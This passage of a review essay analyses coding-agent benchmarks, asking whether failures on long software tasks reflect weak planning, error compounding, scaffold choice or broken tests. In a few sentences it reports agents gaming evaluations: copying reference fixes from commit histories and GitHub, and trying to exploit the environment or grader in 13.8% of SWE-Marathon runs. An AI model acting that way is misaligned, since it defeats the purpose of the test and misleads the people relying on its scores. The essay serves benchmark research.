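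### The figure that kept doubling

The task matplotlib-23476 shows what repairing the wrong place looks like. Matplotlib is a plotting library, and each figure has a resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-resolution screen, such as an M1 Mac's, matplotlib doubles the figure's DPI for display and keeps the original number in a separate attribute, `_original_dpi`. The bug appears when someone saves the figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects:

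1. A figure has a DPI of 200, and the screen code doubles it to 400.
2. The method `__getstate__`, which decides what pickle stores, saves the 400.
3. When the user loads the figure, matplotlib takes 400 as the original value and doubles it to 800.

The reference patch adds three lines to `__getstate__` that restore the original DPI before saving. The best agent took 61 steps on the task. It found the right file, `figure.py`, and worked out that the DPI was doubling, but then edited four files in the display code to try to stop the doubling. The display needs the doubled value, and the bug is that this value gets saved.

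This looks mostly like a failure of causal understanding. Lookahead depth counts the agent's own future steps, and the repair takes only one edit. The save, the load and the redrawing are events inside the program, so predicting them requires knowing how the existing code works.

The two abilities overlap. An agent could have imagined both repairs, followed each through a save and a load, and picked the better one. That would be shallow lookahead, and it only works if the agent knows where the saved number comes from. An agent with the wrong idea of how the DPI moves through the program would gain nothing by imagining five more edits, but it might gain a lot from an experiment that simulates a high-resolution screen, saves and loads a figure twice, and prints the DPI each time. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the agents' repairs passed the agents' own tests, so those tests must not have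 covered what the hidden tests checked.

Some of the 12 tasks may also be unfair. Mehtiyev and Assunção judged the agents' patches against the reference patches. In one Django task, the agent followed the fix proposed in the issue, but the developers had redesigned the code instead. OpenAI's audit showed that faulty tasks are common among those a strong model keeps failing.

### The right function and the wrong patch

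Outside these 12 tasks, too, agents often fail after finding the right code. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues examined 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. When the five stronger models worked on Verified in SWE-agent and OpenHands, 60% to 69% of their failed runs edited at least half of the functions in the reference patch. When the researchers told GPT-5 each time it had opened a relevant file, its score rose only 4.6 points, from 66.0%. Failures to find the right code were much more common on PolyBench, a benchmark in four programming languages.

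Kim and colleagues then classified 914 of the failures that had reached the right functions. In 97, the agent wrote an edit that closely resembled part of the reference patch and later overwrote or damaged it. In five of those, the earlier edit was identical to the reference patch and passed the hidden tests when they submitted it. These agents had solved the task without detecting it, so a better test, or a rule that saves any version that passes the existing tests, would help them more than deeper lookahead.

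### Predicting difficulty from the patch and the repository

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) reports a strong connection between patch size and difficulty, although the 12 unsolved tasks might suggest there is little. This much larger study used runs of one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. The agent attempted each task about five times on average and solved 67.5% of the tasks at least once. Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 features of each task without running an agent, trained a statistical model on 80% of the tasks, and used it to predict which of the remaining tasks the agent would solve.

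The predictions had an AUC of 0.863. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved task, the solved task had the higher predicted chance of success 86.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reference patch only | 0.846 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Issue text only | 0.599 |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The most influential features were the number of lines deleted, the number of separate blocks of edits, and the distance between those blocks. Higher values of each predicted failure, as did larger and more complicated repositories. The text features mostly measure grammar and ambiguity, not whether the issue reveals the location or the fix, so their low score doesn't mean that hints are useless.

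The repository result may be partly an artefact. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so the same repository can appear in both the training and the test data. With about 29 tasks per repository, the model could learn that the agent usually fails in one project and succeeds in another, and use the file counts to identify the project. Splitting by repository would show how much of the 0.839 remains. The tasks also come from two collections, and if one is harder, features that reveal a task's collection would predict success.

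The two studies are compatible. An AUC of 0.863 still leaves about one pair in seven in the wrong order. Mehtiyev and Assunção selected only unsolved tasks with short patches, and these 12 exceptions make up only 2.4% of Verified. They also found that larger patches went with lower resolve rates, with a rank correlation of −0.38 (on a scale from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two orderings match). Patch size is therefore a reasonable guide to average difficulty but a poor guide to any particular task.

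Scattered edits may be hard for reasons unrelated to planning. An agent has to find every place that needs changing, and each edit is another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each edit right 90% of the time, independently, it completes five edits correctly in 59% of attempts, even if they are unrelated renames that can be made in any order. None of the 54 features measures whether one edit constrains another, so the study can't distinguish tasks that require a wide search from those that require a long chain of dependent choices.

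### Why long runs look both worse and better

Run length could serve as a rough proxy for planning, because an agent that plans badly might take unnecessary steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that earlier studies found failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were also longer for all 19 of their agents, by 14% to 112%.

The direction reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. Over the 416 tasks with mixed results, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks, or 63%. (They report the difference as 10%, which is relative to the longer average. Relative to the shorter one it is 11%.)

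Both patterns can hold at once because harder tasks take more steps, and so do some of the better agents. Suppose that a careful agent and a hasty agent each make 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 40 steps, 90 successes | 60 steps, 60 successes |
| Hasty agent | 20 steps, 60 successes | 40 steps, 20 successes |

The averages then depend on how we group the runs:

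| Runs compared | Mean length of successes | Mean length of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, both tasks | 48 | 56 |
| Hasty agent, both tasks | 25 | 33 |
| Easy task, both agents | 32 | 24 |
| Hard task, both agents | 55 | 47 |

Each agent's failures are longer on average than its successes because more of them come from the hard task. Within each task, however, successes are longer on average than failures because more of them come from the careful agent. Length has no effect on success in this example, since an agent takes the same number of steps on a task whether it passes or fails.

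To learn whether extra steps help, researchers would have to compare repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 64,380 runs from 126 combinations of model and scaffold, and successful runs tended to be shorter in at least 88% of the combinations. But a larger dataset doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each combination's successes and failures come from tasks of different difficulty.

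Other signals are even less consistent. Ma and colleagues found that a lower error rate went with success in 47 combinations and with failure in 48. An error may mean that an agent is lost, or that it has run a useful test and is about to fix the problem it exposed.

### Reading first and editing late

How agents spend their steps separates strong from weak ones more clearly than how many they take. Mehtiyev and Assunção calculated three rank correlations with the resolve rate across the 19 agents:

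| Behaviour | Correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

The timing of the first edit ranged from immediately, for an agent running Claude 3 Opus, to around step 9, for one running Claude Opus 4.5.

With only 19 agents, it is hard to tell whether planning before acting makes agents better, because Claude Opus 4.5 is also a much newer model that writes better code. On a Django task with a one-line fix, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 took 37 and 36 actions in the same scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet made one clean edit and passed. GPT-4 found the right file, then made 28 edits or attempted edits with syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. More foresight would not have helped GPT-4 much until it could write valid code.

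Checking isn't always necessary either. One agent, built on ByteDance's Doubao model, solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. A long stretch of reading can be a bad sign. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) found stretches of at least ten searches or file reads, with no edit or test between them, in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. These stretches were also about twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, so task difficulty may explain much of the gap.

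Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the amount six agents prepared before editing barely changed with the number of lines in the reference patch. If late editing came from planning, agents should prepare more for complicated tasks. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large repairs, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about step 9.5. At every patch size, strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checking, and weak agents spent 12% to 19%. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that each agent applies a fixed strategy regardless of what the task demands.

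That may go too far, because an agent can't see the reference patch and the patch's size is an unreliable measure of difficulty. All 19 agents also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so they adjust how much they do, even if they don't change how they start.

Still, there is strong evidence that agents have stable habits. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examined 143,209 runs and summarised each agent's behaviour with eight numbers, such as the share of its actions that read files and how often it switched between types of action. An agent's profile from one half of the repositories identified it among 111 agents in the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in which tasks the agents attempted.

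These habits also have little connection to the score. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other, and every pair differed on at least two of six workflow measures. A model's habits can change with its reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest settings tested for Claude Opus 4.8, its average run grew from 31.3 to 54.4 actions, and the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

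### The gap between scaffolds

Scaffold designers can build good habits into an agent's instructions, for instance by telling it to explore before it edits. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the choice of scaffold mattered less with each generation of Claude models, with gaps of 19.4, 3.8 and 0.9 points. Later comparisons give a less tidy picture:

| Model | Lower-scoring scaffold | Higher-scoring scaffold | Gap in points |
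|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 33.6% | OpenHands, 53.0% | 19.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 66.6% | OpenHands, 70.4% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands, 78.3% | Sonar, 79.2% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCode, 71.4% | Claude Code, 77.4% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode, 64.2% | Codex, 78.4% | 14.2 |

The first three rows come from Mehtiyev and Assunção, and the last two from Shu and colleagues. The 0.9-point gap is between a different pair of scaffolds than the two gaps above it. Another scaffold, from EPAM, reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and including it would widen that model's gap to 10.2 points.

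Small gaps in scores may also be noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on Verified, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They also found that the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one simple scaffold and 34.9% in another with more features, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

So the decline looks real for SWE-agent and OpenHands with Claude models, but it doesn't hold in general. Where the gap does shrink, two explanations fit equally well: newer models may supply their own strategy and depend less on instructions, or the tasks may need little strategy once a model writes good code. Small gains from search are ambiguous in the same way.

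### What a trajectory can't show about planning

An agent that plans ahead and one that doesn't can leave identical records of their actions. On the customer-records program, for example, both might read ten files before choosing a storage format, one to compare how each format would handle the later speed requirement and the other because its training rewarded runs that began that way. Badertdinov and Golubev didn't look at the models' reasoning, and they say their profiles are not evidence about problem-solving strategies.

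Agents' written reasoning provides only limited evidence of how far ahead they look. *Inside the Scaffold* cites a study of three agents by Bouzenia and Pradel in which the agent's stated thought and its action mismatched in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, and these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. But even when a thought matches the next action, it is hard to tell whether the agent also considered the action after that.

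An orderly run doesn't prove that the agent planned, either. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 successful runs partly on whether they moved in order from exploration to editing to checking. It rated 20.2% as ideal and 10.7% as lucky passes, which had faults such as repeated blind attempts or missing checks. The lucky passes show that a disorderly process can still solve these tasks. But an agent that always reads, edits and tests in that order would score well on order without looking ahead.

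Researchers would learn more by changing the task than by watching more runs of it. They could give an agent the customer-records program twice, once with a million records and once with a hundred, and keep everything else the same. If the agent picks the database both times, it may just have a habit of using databases. If it picks the database only for a million records, the later requirement has influenced its first choice. Even then, the test wouldn't show whether the agent simulated the steps in between or had learned from training that large collections need an index.

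## Software benchmarks with larger tasks

Benchmark designers have mostly changed tasks by making them bigger. Five suites from 2025 and 2026 replace short fixes with tasks ranging from a hundred-line change to a complete C compiler, and their papers often present low scores as evidence that agents plan badly over long stretches of work. The top score on the oldest suite has since risen from 23% to 99%, although the 99% is on a repaired version of the tasks.

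### How the five suites enlarge a task

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from the histories of 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are private so that the team can check later whether developers tuned their systems to the public ones, and 276 come from code bought from startups. The benchmark excludes changes of ten lines or fewer, and its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Grading works as in SWE-bench, but human writers add a list of requirements to each problem statement and, where the hidden tests call new functions, an "interface" with the exact names of those functions.

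*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses whole releases as tasks. Each of its 48 tasks starts from one published version of a Python project and asks for everything in the notes for the next version, which may mix bug fixes with new features. The average reference patch changes 610.5 lines in 20.9 files, and the average task has 874 tests, all of which must pass. The agent also gets the text of any issues and pull requests linked in the notes, but Le and colleagues deliberately don't divide the work into steps. They say handing over one pull request at a time would be closer to repeated single-issue repair.

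*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 115 tasks, drawn from 17 projects in five programming languages. These are also version upgrades, but much larger, with a median of 3,700 changed lines in 51 files. A written roadmap divides each upgrade into a median of five targets, each with its own hidden tests. A task counts as resolved only if every target passes, but a second measure, the Completion Score, gives partial credit when only some pass. According to the project's page, UniPat AI's *RoadmapBench*, the targets are independent and the agent can take them in any order.

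Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *LongCLI-Bench* by selecting 20 tasks from 958 university programming assignments and 50 tasks from real research and engineering work. They estimate that an expert would need more than 1,000 minutes for the average task. Their tests score each step as well as giving an overall pass or fail. Feng and colleagues say that the tasks from real work form chains, in which the result of one step determines whether the next is feasible.

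The largest tasks are the 20 in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026). One is to write a C compiler in Rust, and another is to build a copy of the chat program Slack. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, while agents are given two to ten hours. The average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, but that figure counts text again each time the model rereads it. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token history every turn would reach that total in about 270 turns.

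| Suite | Files changed | Lines changed | Stages | Requirements in order? | Intermediate tests visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4.1 (mean) | 107.4 (mean) | One change, with a list of requirements | No | No |
| SWE-EVO | 20.9 (mean) | 610.5 (mean) | One release, often many pull requests | No, on purpose | No |
| RoadmapBench | 51 (median) | 3,700 (median) | 5 targets (median) | No, any order is allowed | No |
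| LongCLI-Bench | – | – | Separately scored steps | Some tasks form a chain | Only between attempts, in one optional mode |
| SWE-Marathon | – | – | One whole project | No, only outcomes | In most tasks, with stricter hidden checks at the end |

LongCLI-Bench tasks average 104 files and more than 15,000 lines, but those figures describe the code in each task, not how much of it changes. Larger tasks in this table don't consistently have parts that depend more on each other. RoadmapBench has the largest reported patches, but it describes the parts of its tasks as independent.

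At launch, the best scores were 39.1% on RoadmapBench (Claude Opus 4.7), 16.7% on LongCLI-Bench (Claude Opus 4.6) and under 30% on SWE-Marathon. SWE-Marathon tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts each at every task. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of SWE-EVO, compared with 72.8% of SWE-Bench Verified. Le and colleagues give GPT-5.4's 25% as the best SWE-EVO score, but their results also include 39.6% for GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 reached that score in SWE-agent, where it solved 19 tasks, but it solved only two in OpenHands. All these results predate the models that now lead on SWE-Bench Pro, so they are probably out of date.

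### From 23% to 99% on SWE-Bench Pro

When SWE-Bench Pro came out, GPT-5 had the top score, solving 23.3% of the public tasks, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, as OpenAI noted when it withdrew its support for the benchmark. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a November leaderboard summary, lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Scale AI's own leaderboard, where every model runs in the same scaffold, the top score is 61.5%, from Muse Spark 1.1. The last two scores come from different models and set-ups, so the gap between them has no single explanation.

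Auditors found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro's original tasks. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and its human reviewers flagged 249. Some tests required details missing from the prompt, and some prompts suggested the wrong behaviour. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which is one reason a score can exceed 70% on a benchmark with about 30% broken tasks. A separate audit of the whole set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

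Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026) had two language models judge whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Both flagged 35% of the public Pro tasks and 23% of Verified. To check these judgements on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect tests, then regraded patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because a looser test is also easier to pass by mistake. But when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, only 29% of the failed patches passed.

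Models also copied the answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models took fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. During a later repair of the benchmark, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks once the engineers blocked GitHub.

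*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving 642. During an attempt, the agent can access only its own model over the network. When reviewers corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text alone. The paper also identifies 51 "Hard" tasks that at least two of five model families failed.

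| System | V2, 642 tasks | Hard, 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 in mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Some of the rise came from the repairs. In one task, the agent was instructed to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder name if an application's own name was unreadable. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No set-up solved the task until Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, after which all five frontier systems they checked solved it.

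Deng and colleagues described their tasks as work that might take a professional hours to days. V2 limits each attempt to 50 minutes. Kimi K3 scored 97.5% using mini-swe-agent, which gives the model one command-line tool and no tree search or separate planner. The tasks therefore do not require external planning tools, although Kimi K3 may plan in its own reasoning or have memorized some of the fixes, which were public before the model existed.

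### A Google Books task taken apart

Deng and colleagues print one task in full. It comes from Open Library, a site that aims to have a web page for every book. When someone submits an incomplete record, the site looks the book up on Amazon to fill the gaps. The task is to try Google Books when Amazon has no result. It divides into about eight parts:

| Part of the change | Builds on | What the task text already settles |
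|---|---|---|
| Fetch a book's data from Google | Nothing | Function name, input and output |
| Convert it to an Open Library record | The fetched data | Function name and ten required fields |
| Stage the record, meaning store it ready for import | The converted record | What to do if Google returns several matches |
| Try Google when Amazon finds nothing | Staging | The exact conditions |
| Make the import script use the new lookup | The Google fallback | Which function to call, and the web address behind it |
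| Accept `google_books` as a source | Nothing | The exact text and file |
| Add new source identifiers to a record without replacing the old ones | Nothing | The behaviour and the function to change |
| Move the shared lookup code into a general class | Nothing | The class names and what each class does |

The first five parts form a chain, so the dependency depth is five if we divide the work this way. An agent can do the other three at almost any time.

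The format of the converted record is the early choice with the most consequences. If an agent stores the authors in a form that the import system can't read, the fetching, conversion and staging code might all appear to work until the site tries to import the book. But the task text lists the fields and requires them to match the structure the import system expects, so the agent can look up the right form before it writes anything.

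How to share code between the Amazon and Google lookups is a harder design question. Amazon lookups go out in batches of up to ten, and an agent that built everything around those batches might have to restructure its code when it added Google. But the interface in the task text already specifies a general class that handles items one at a time and an Amazon version that collects them into batches, so the agent doesn't need the foresight to choose this design itself.

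The remaining task requires a fair amount of careful work but little lookahead. An agent could write the functions in the order the table lists them and test each with a sample record. If it gets one wrong, it can usually fix that function without changing the others. A developer given only the request to "add Google Books" would probably need more lookahead, because they would also have to design the interface.

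### What size adds besides lookahead

A large task gives an agent more places to fail. On SWE-EVO, the tasks that no system solved came from releases with an average of 14.84 linked pull requests, compared with 1.67 for the easiest group. The unsolved tasks might be harder because their pull requests depend on one another, or just because there are more of them. On RoadmapBench, Claude Opus 4.7 had a Completion Score of 0.692 but finished every target in only 39.1% of tasks. That gap could arise even if the targets were independent, because five independent targets that each had a 69% chance of success would all succeed only 16% of the time.

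Under strict grading, one small mistake can fail a whole task. On LongCLI-Bench, agents kept more than 98% of the existing checks working on average, but in 12% to 30% of cases they broke at least one and so failed the task.

Larger tasks also take more reading, and agents can run out of room or money before they finish. Deng and colleagues report scores for two models both with and without a spending limit of $2 per task:

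| Model | With the $2 limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9% | 41.8% |

If the spending limit accounts for the difference, it affected Sonnet 4's results more than most improvements to agents described so far. In the failures that Deng and colleagues examined, Sonnet 4 exceeded the amount of text it could read at once in 35.6%, and in another 17.0% it kept reading files without making a change. Either better foresight or a better search tool might help an agent waste less of its budget.

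Vague requirements also lower scores considerably. Without the added requirements and interface, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, such as those that use a particular function name. The drop is therefore hard to use as a measure of design ability, even though designing an interface seems to demand the most lookahead in the Google Books task.

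Some large tasks may still demand a lot of lookahead, most likely those in SWE-Marathon. Someone who writes a C compiler has to choose early how the program will represent the code it is translating, and a poor choice could make later features very awkward to add. The Slack copy must run on several machines and survive crashes, so a storage design that works for one machine could fail late in the task, much like the text file in the customer-records example. But most SWE-Marathon tasks provide tests that the agent can run as it works, and it can rewrite a bad design if the tests expose the problem early enough.

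### Claims about weak planning

Feng and colleagues make the most direct claim, that strategic planning and execution are the main bottlenecks. They found that agents improved somewhat when they could retry after seeing test results from a previous attempt, but improved more when a person gave them a plan or guided them as they worked. The conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison, because a person's plan, like the ones Claude wrote for Qwen3-Coder-30B, can contain facts about the task as well as an order of work. A better control would give the agent the same facts in a scrambled list. If the ordered plan still helped more, that would show the order itself matters.

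They also found that most tasks stalled at less than 30% completion, and they take this to mean that critical failures happen early. That could be right for the tasks that form a chain. In other tasks, a single serious fault introduced at the end might keep the program from starting, so that it fails nearly every check.

The recorded causes of failure provide little direct evidence that poor planning is responsible. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures on SWE-EVO were failures to follow instructions, which Le and colleagues interpret as difficulty with complex release notes. A language model assigned those labels, and the researchers have not yet checked them against human judgement. Desai and colleagues found that SWE-Marathon agents often failed to check their own work properly, declared a task infeasible or stopped too soon. They also found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader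 in 13.8% of runs.

The SWE-Bench Pro labels could hardly have revealed bad planning. Deng and colleagues gave a model the last 20 turns of each failed run and asked it to pick a cause from a list that had no entry for planning. A poor design choice at turn 5 of a 50-turn run would fall outside those 20 turns, and the model would probably label the result a "wrong solution".

Low scores also partly reflect how the designers chose their tasks. Feng and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex on the candidate assignments and removed those it handled easily. Xu and colleagues finalised a task only if stronger and weaker models scored differently on it. Both are sensible ways to build a test, but they select tasks that models find hard for any reason, whether that is the need for foresight or an unfamiliar programming library.

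To learn more, researchers would need to hold the amount of work constant. SWE-EVO would be easy to start with, because its releases already consist of separate pull requests. An agent could receive these pull requests one at a time, with the same total budget and the same final tests. A higher score would show that dividing the work helps, though the agent might benefit from clearer instructions as much as from having less to plan.

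A more direct test would force the agents' first move, as the knowledge-graph experiments did. Researchers could start some agents on the Slack copy with a storage design that suits several machines, and others with a design that suits only one. If the first group did much better, that would show that the early choice matters. The researchers could then let a third group choose and see how often it picked the better design before any test had exposed the difference.

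## Separating the length of a task from its dependence on earlier choices

An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a longer task, even if it plans just as well as on a short one. If it has an independent 80% chance of repairing each of four unrelated bugs, it repairs all four with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%.

Researchers call this error compounding. If every step succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which success drops to some level s:

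H = ln s / ln p.

With s set at 50%, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Length at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it would let the model complete tasks ten times as long. So when models start to complete longer tasks, they may have become more accurate at each step rather than better at planning.

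The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither is true of coding agents. They often repair an error when a test exposes it, which makes p^n too pessimistic. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an error they miss can make later steps harder. It is most useful as a baseline to compare with what agents do.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues build their statistic, the horizon residual, on a baseline of this kind. An evaluator first divides the task into stages, each with its own test. The agent then attempts each stage separately, from a checkpoint where all the earlier stages are already correct. If q_i is its success rate on stage i, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

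P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

The same agent also attempts the whole task from start to finish, with no resets, and succeeds at a rate P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

If the agent fixes all four bugs in only 10% of full runs, then Γ = ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. It succeeds about a quarter as often as its results on the separate repairs predict. A residual of zero would mean that the full run is no harder than the separate repairs taken together. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in the full run, perhaps because it gets to know the code.

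The residual can also be split by stage. Let r_i be the chance of passing stage i in a full run, given that the agent has passed every earlier stage. Multiplying the r_i gives P_observed, so

Γ = Σ ln(q_i / r_i).

A large term marks the stage where the loss appears, but an earlier stage may have caused it. In the migration from schema to storage to API to client, suppose the agent passes each stage 80% of the time from a correct start, but half the time it picks a schema that passes the schema tests and makes the API impossible to build. Its success rate at the API stage then drops to 40%, and it completes about 20% of full runs instead of 41%. The residual is ln 2, or 0.69, all of it at the API stage. The agent could have avoided this loss by looking two steps ahead when it chose the schema.

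The residual would be the same if half the runs left an ordinary bug in the schema code that only the API tests exposed. Peng and colleagues list other possible causes, such as a long transcript that distracts the model, a forgotten goal or a failure to recover from a mistake. The comparison can also be unfair, because an agent that gets a fresh budget for each stage may have more time in total, and a checkpoint can reveal where the work has to happen. A positive residual can therefore come from a failure of lookahead, but it doesn't prove one.

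It also takes many runs to measure. Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance,

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − q_i) / (m_i q_i) + (1 − P_observed) / (m_0 P_observed),

where m_i is the number of attempts at stage i and m_0 the number of full runs. With 50 of each, the residual of 1.41 has a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 2.3. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, because only about five of them succeed.

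### Crossing depth with difficulty

To learn why long tasks fail, Peng and colleagues propose varying the depth of the chain and the difficulty of its stages separately:

| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow chain | Independent repairs whose tests show what is wrong | Independent repairs with ambiguous failures or security constraints |
| Deep chain | A migration with clear instructions and strong checks at each stage | A migration across several modules, with little feedback and difficult recovery |

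Each comparison should keep the number of stages the same. A comparison of shallow and deep chains should also match the success rates on stages attempted separately. If the agent still did worse on deep chains, it would have trouble with the dependence between stages, not just with the amount of work.

Even this design would not isolate lookahead, because strong checks let an agent complete a deep migration one stage at a time. The harder migration also changes the feedback and how much work it takes to recover from mistakes. A test of lookahead must also vary whether an early choice has a late consequence that no earlier check reveals. None of the nine studies that Peng and colleagues compare carries out Peng and colleagues' full procedure, but two include its central comparison, between a correct starting point and one that the agent made.

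### The same bugs from correct and inherited code

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 100 chains of real bug fixes from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all. Nearly every chain has three bugs, in the order the developers fixed them, with some overlap in the code they changed. Seven models attempted each chain from different starting points. In one condition, every bug started from code that contained the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs. In the others, the agent had to build on its own patches, either in a new conversation for each bug or in one continuous conversation. The results are averages over the seven models and three ways of managing the conversation:

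| Code the agent starts from | Bugs solved | Whole chains solved |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| Its own earlier patches, new conversation | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| Its own earlier patches, same conversation | 36.9% | 16.7% |

The later bugs were not harder in themselves. GPT-5.5 solved 61% of the first bugs in a chain, 70% of the second and 76% of the third when it started from correct code. It solved 63%, 41% and 28% when it started from its own code, with a new conversation each time.

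Jin and colleagues give more weight to the fall in bugs solved, because one failure fails a whole chain. But whole chains are more informative about lookahead. In a planning failure like the schema example, an early change passes its own tests but makes a later change fail, which should reduce the number of completed chains. The models solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when working from correct code and in 17.0% when working from their own code. The first figure serves as a rough P_expected, so the residual is ln(20.0 / 17.0), or only about 0.16.

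Working from their own code seems to hurt agents mostly after they fail to fix an earlier bug. Under this condition, they solved the third bug in about 22% of chains and the whole chain in 17%, so most of their successes on the third bug came after they had solved the other two. Agents that had fixed the earlier bugs correctly apparently did almost as well as agents that started from the developers' code. With 100 short chains and such low success rates, the comparison could miss a moderate difference.

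The examples also point to ordinary mistakes. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted a script that reproduced the second bug but didn't fix it. It then failed to fix the third bug, which it could fix when it started from correct code. In another chain, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files in the developers' patch, and the incomplete package stopped the next bug's tests from running. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, earlier patches that did too little outnumbered those that did too much by about nine to one.

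Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were "chain errors", meaning that the same system solved the bug when it started from correct code. The paper attributes all 318 to the inherited code, which is too strong, because an agent that solves a bug 60% of the time will sometimes pass one attempt and fail another from the same starting point. Estimating how often this happens would require repeating the runs or counting the bugs that the system solved from the inherited code but not from correct code.

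The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main results show a gap of 22 percentage points. When the paper's appendix divides the bugs by source dataset, agents still do worse in every group when working from their own code, but by only 2 to 11 points. Gaps that small can't average out to 22 points, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

### Scores that remember old mistakes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different Deng from the first author of SWE-Bench Pro) made a similar comparison with larger pieces of work. It grouped the commits between releases of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent change averaging 570 lines, with 109 dependencies between them. Models scored above 80% when they started each milestone from correct code. When they worked continuously on a single codebase, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet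 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These percentages are not success rates, so they can't go into the formula for the residual. Each milestone's score is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

- recall = fixed / required
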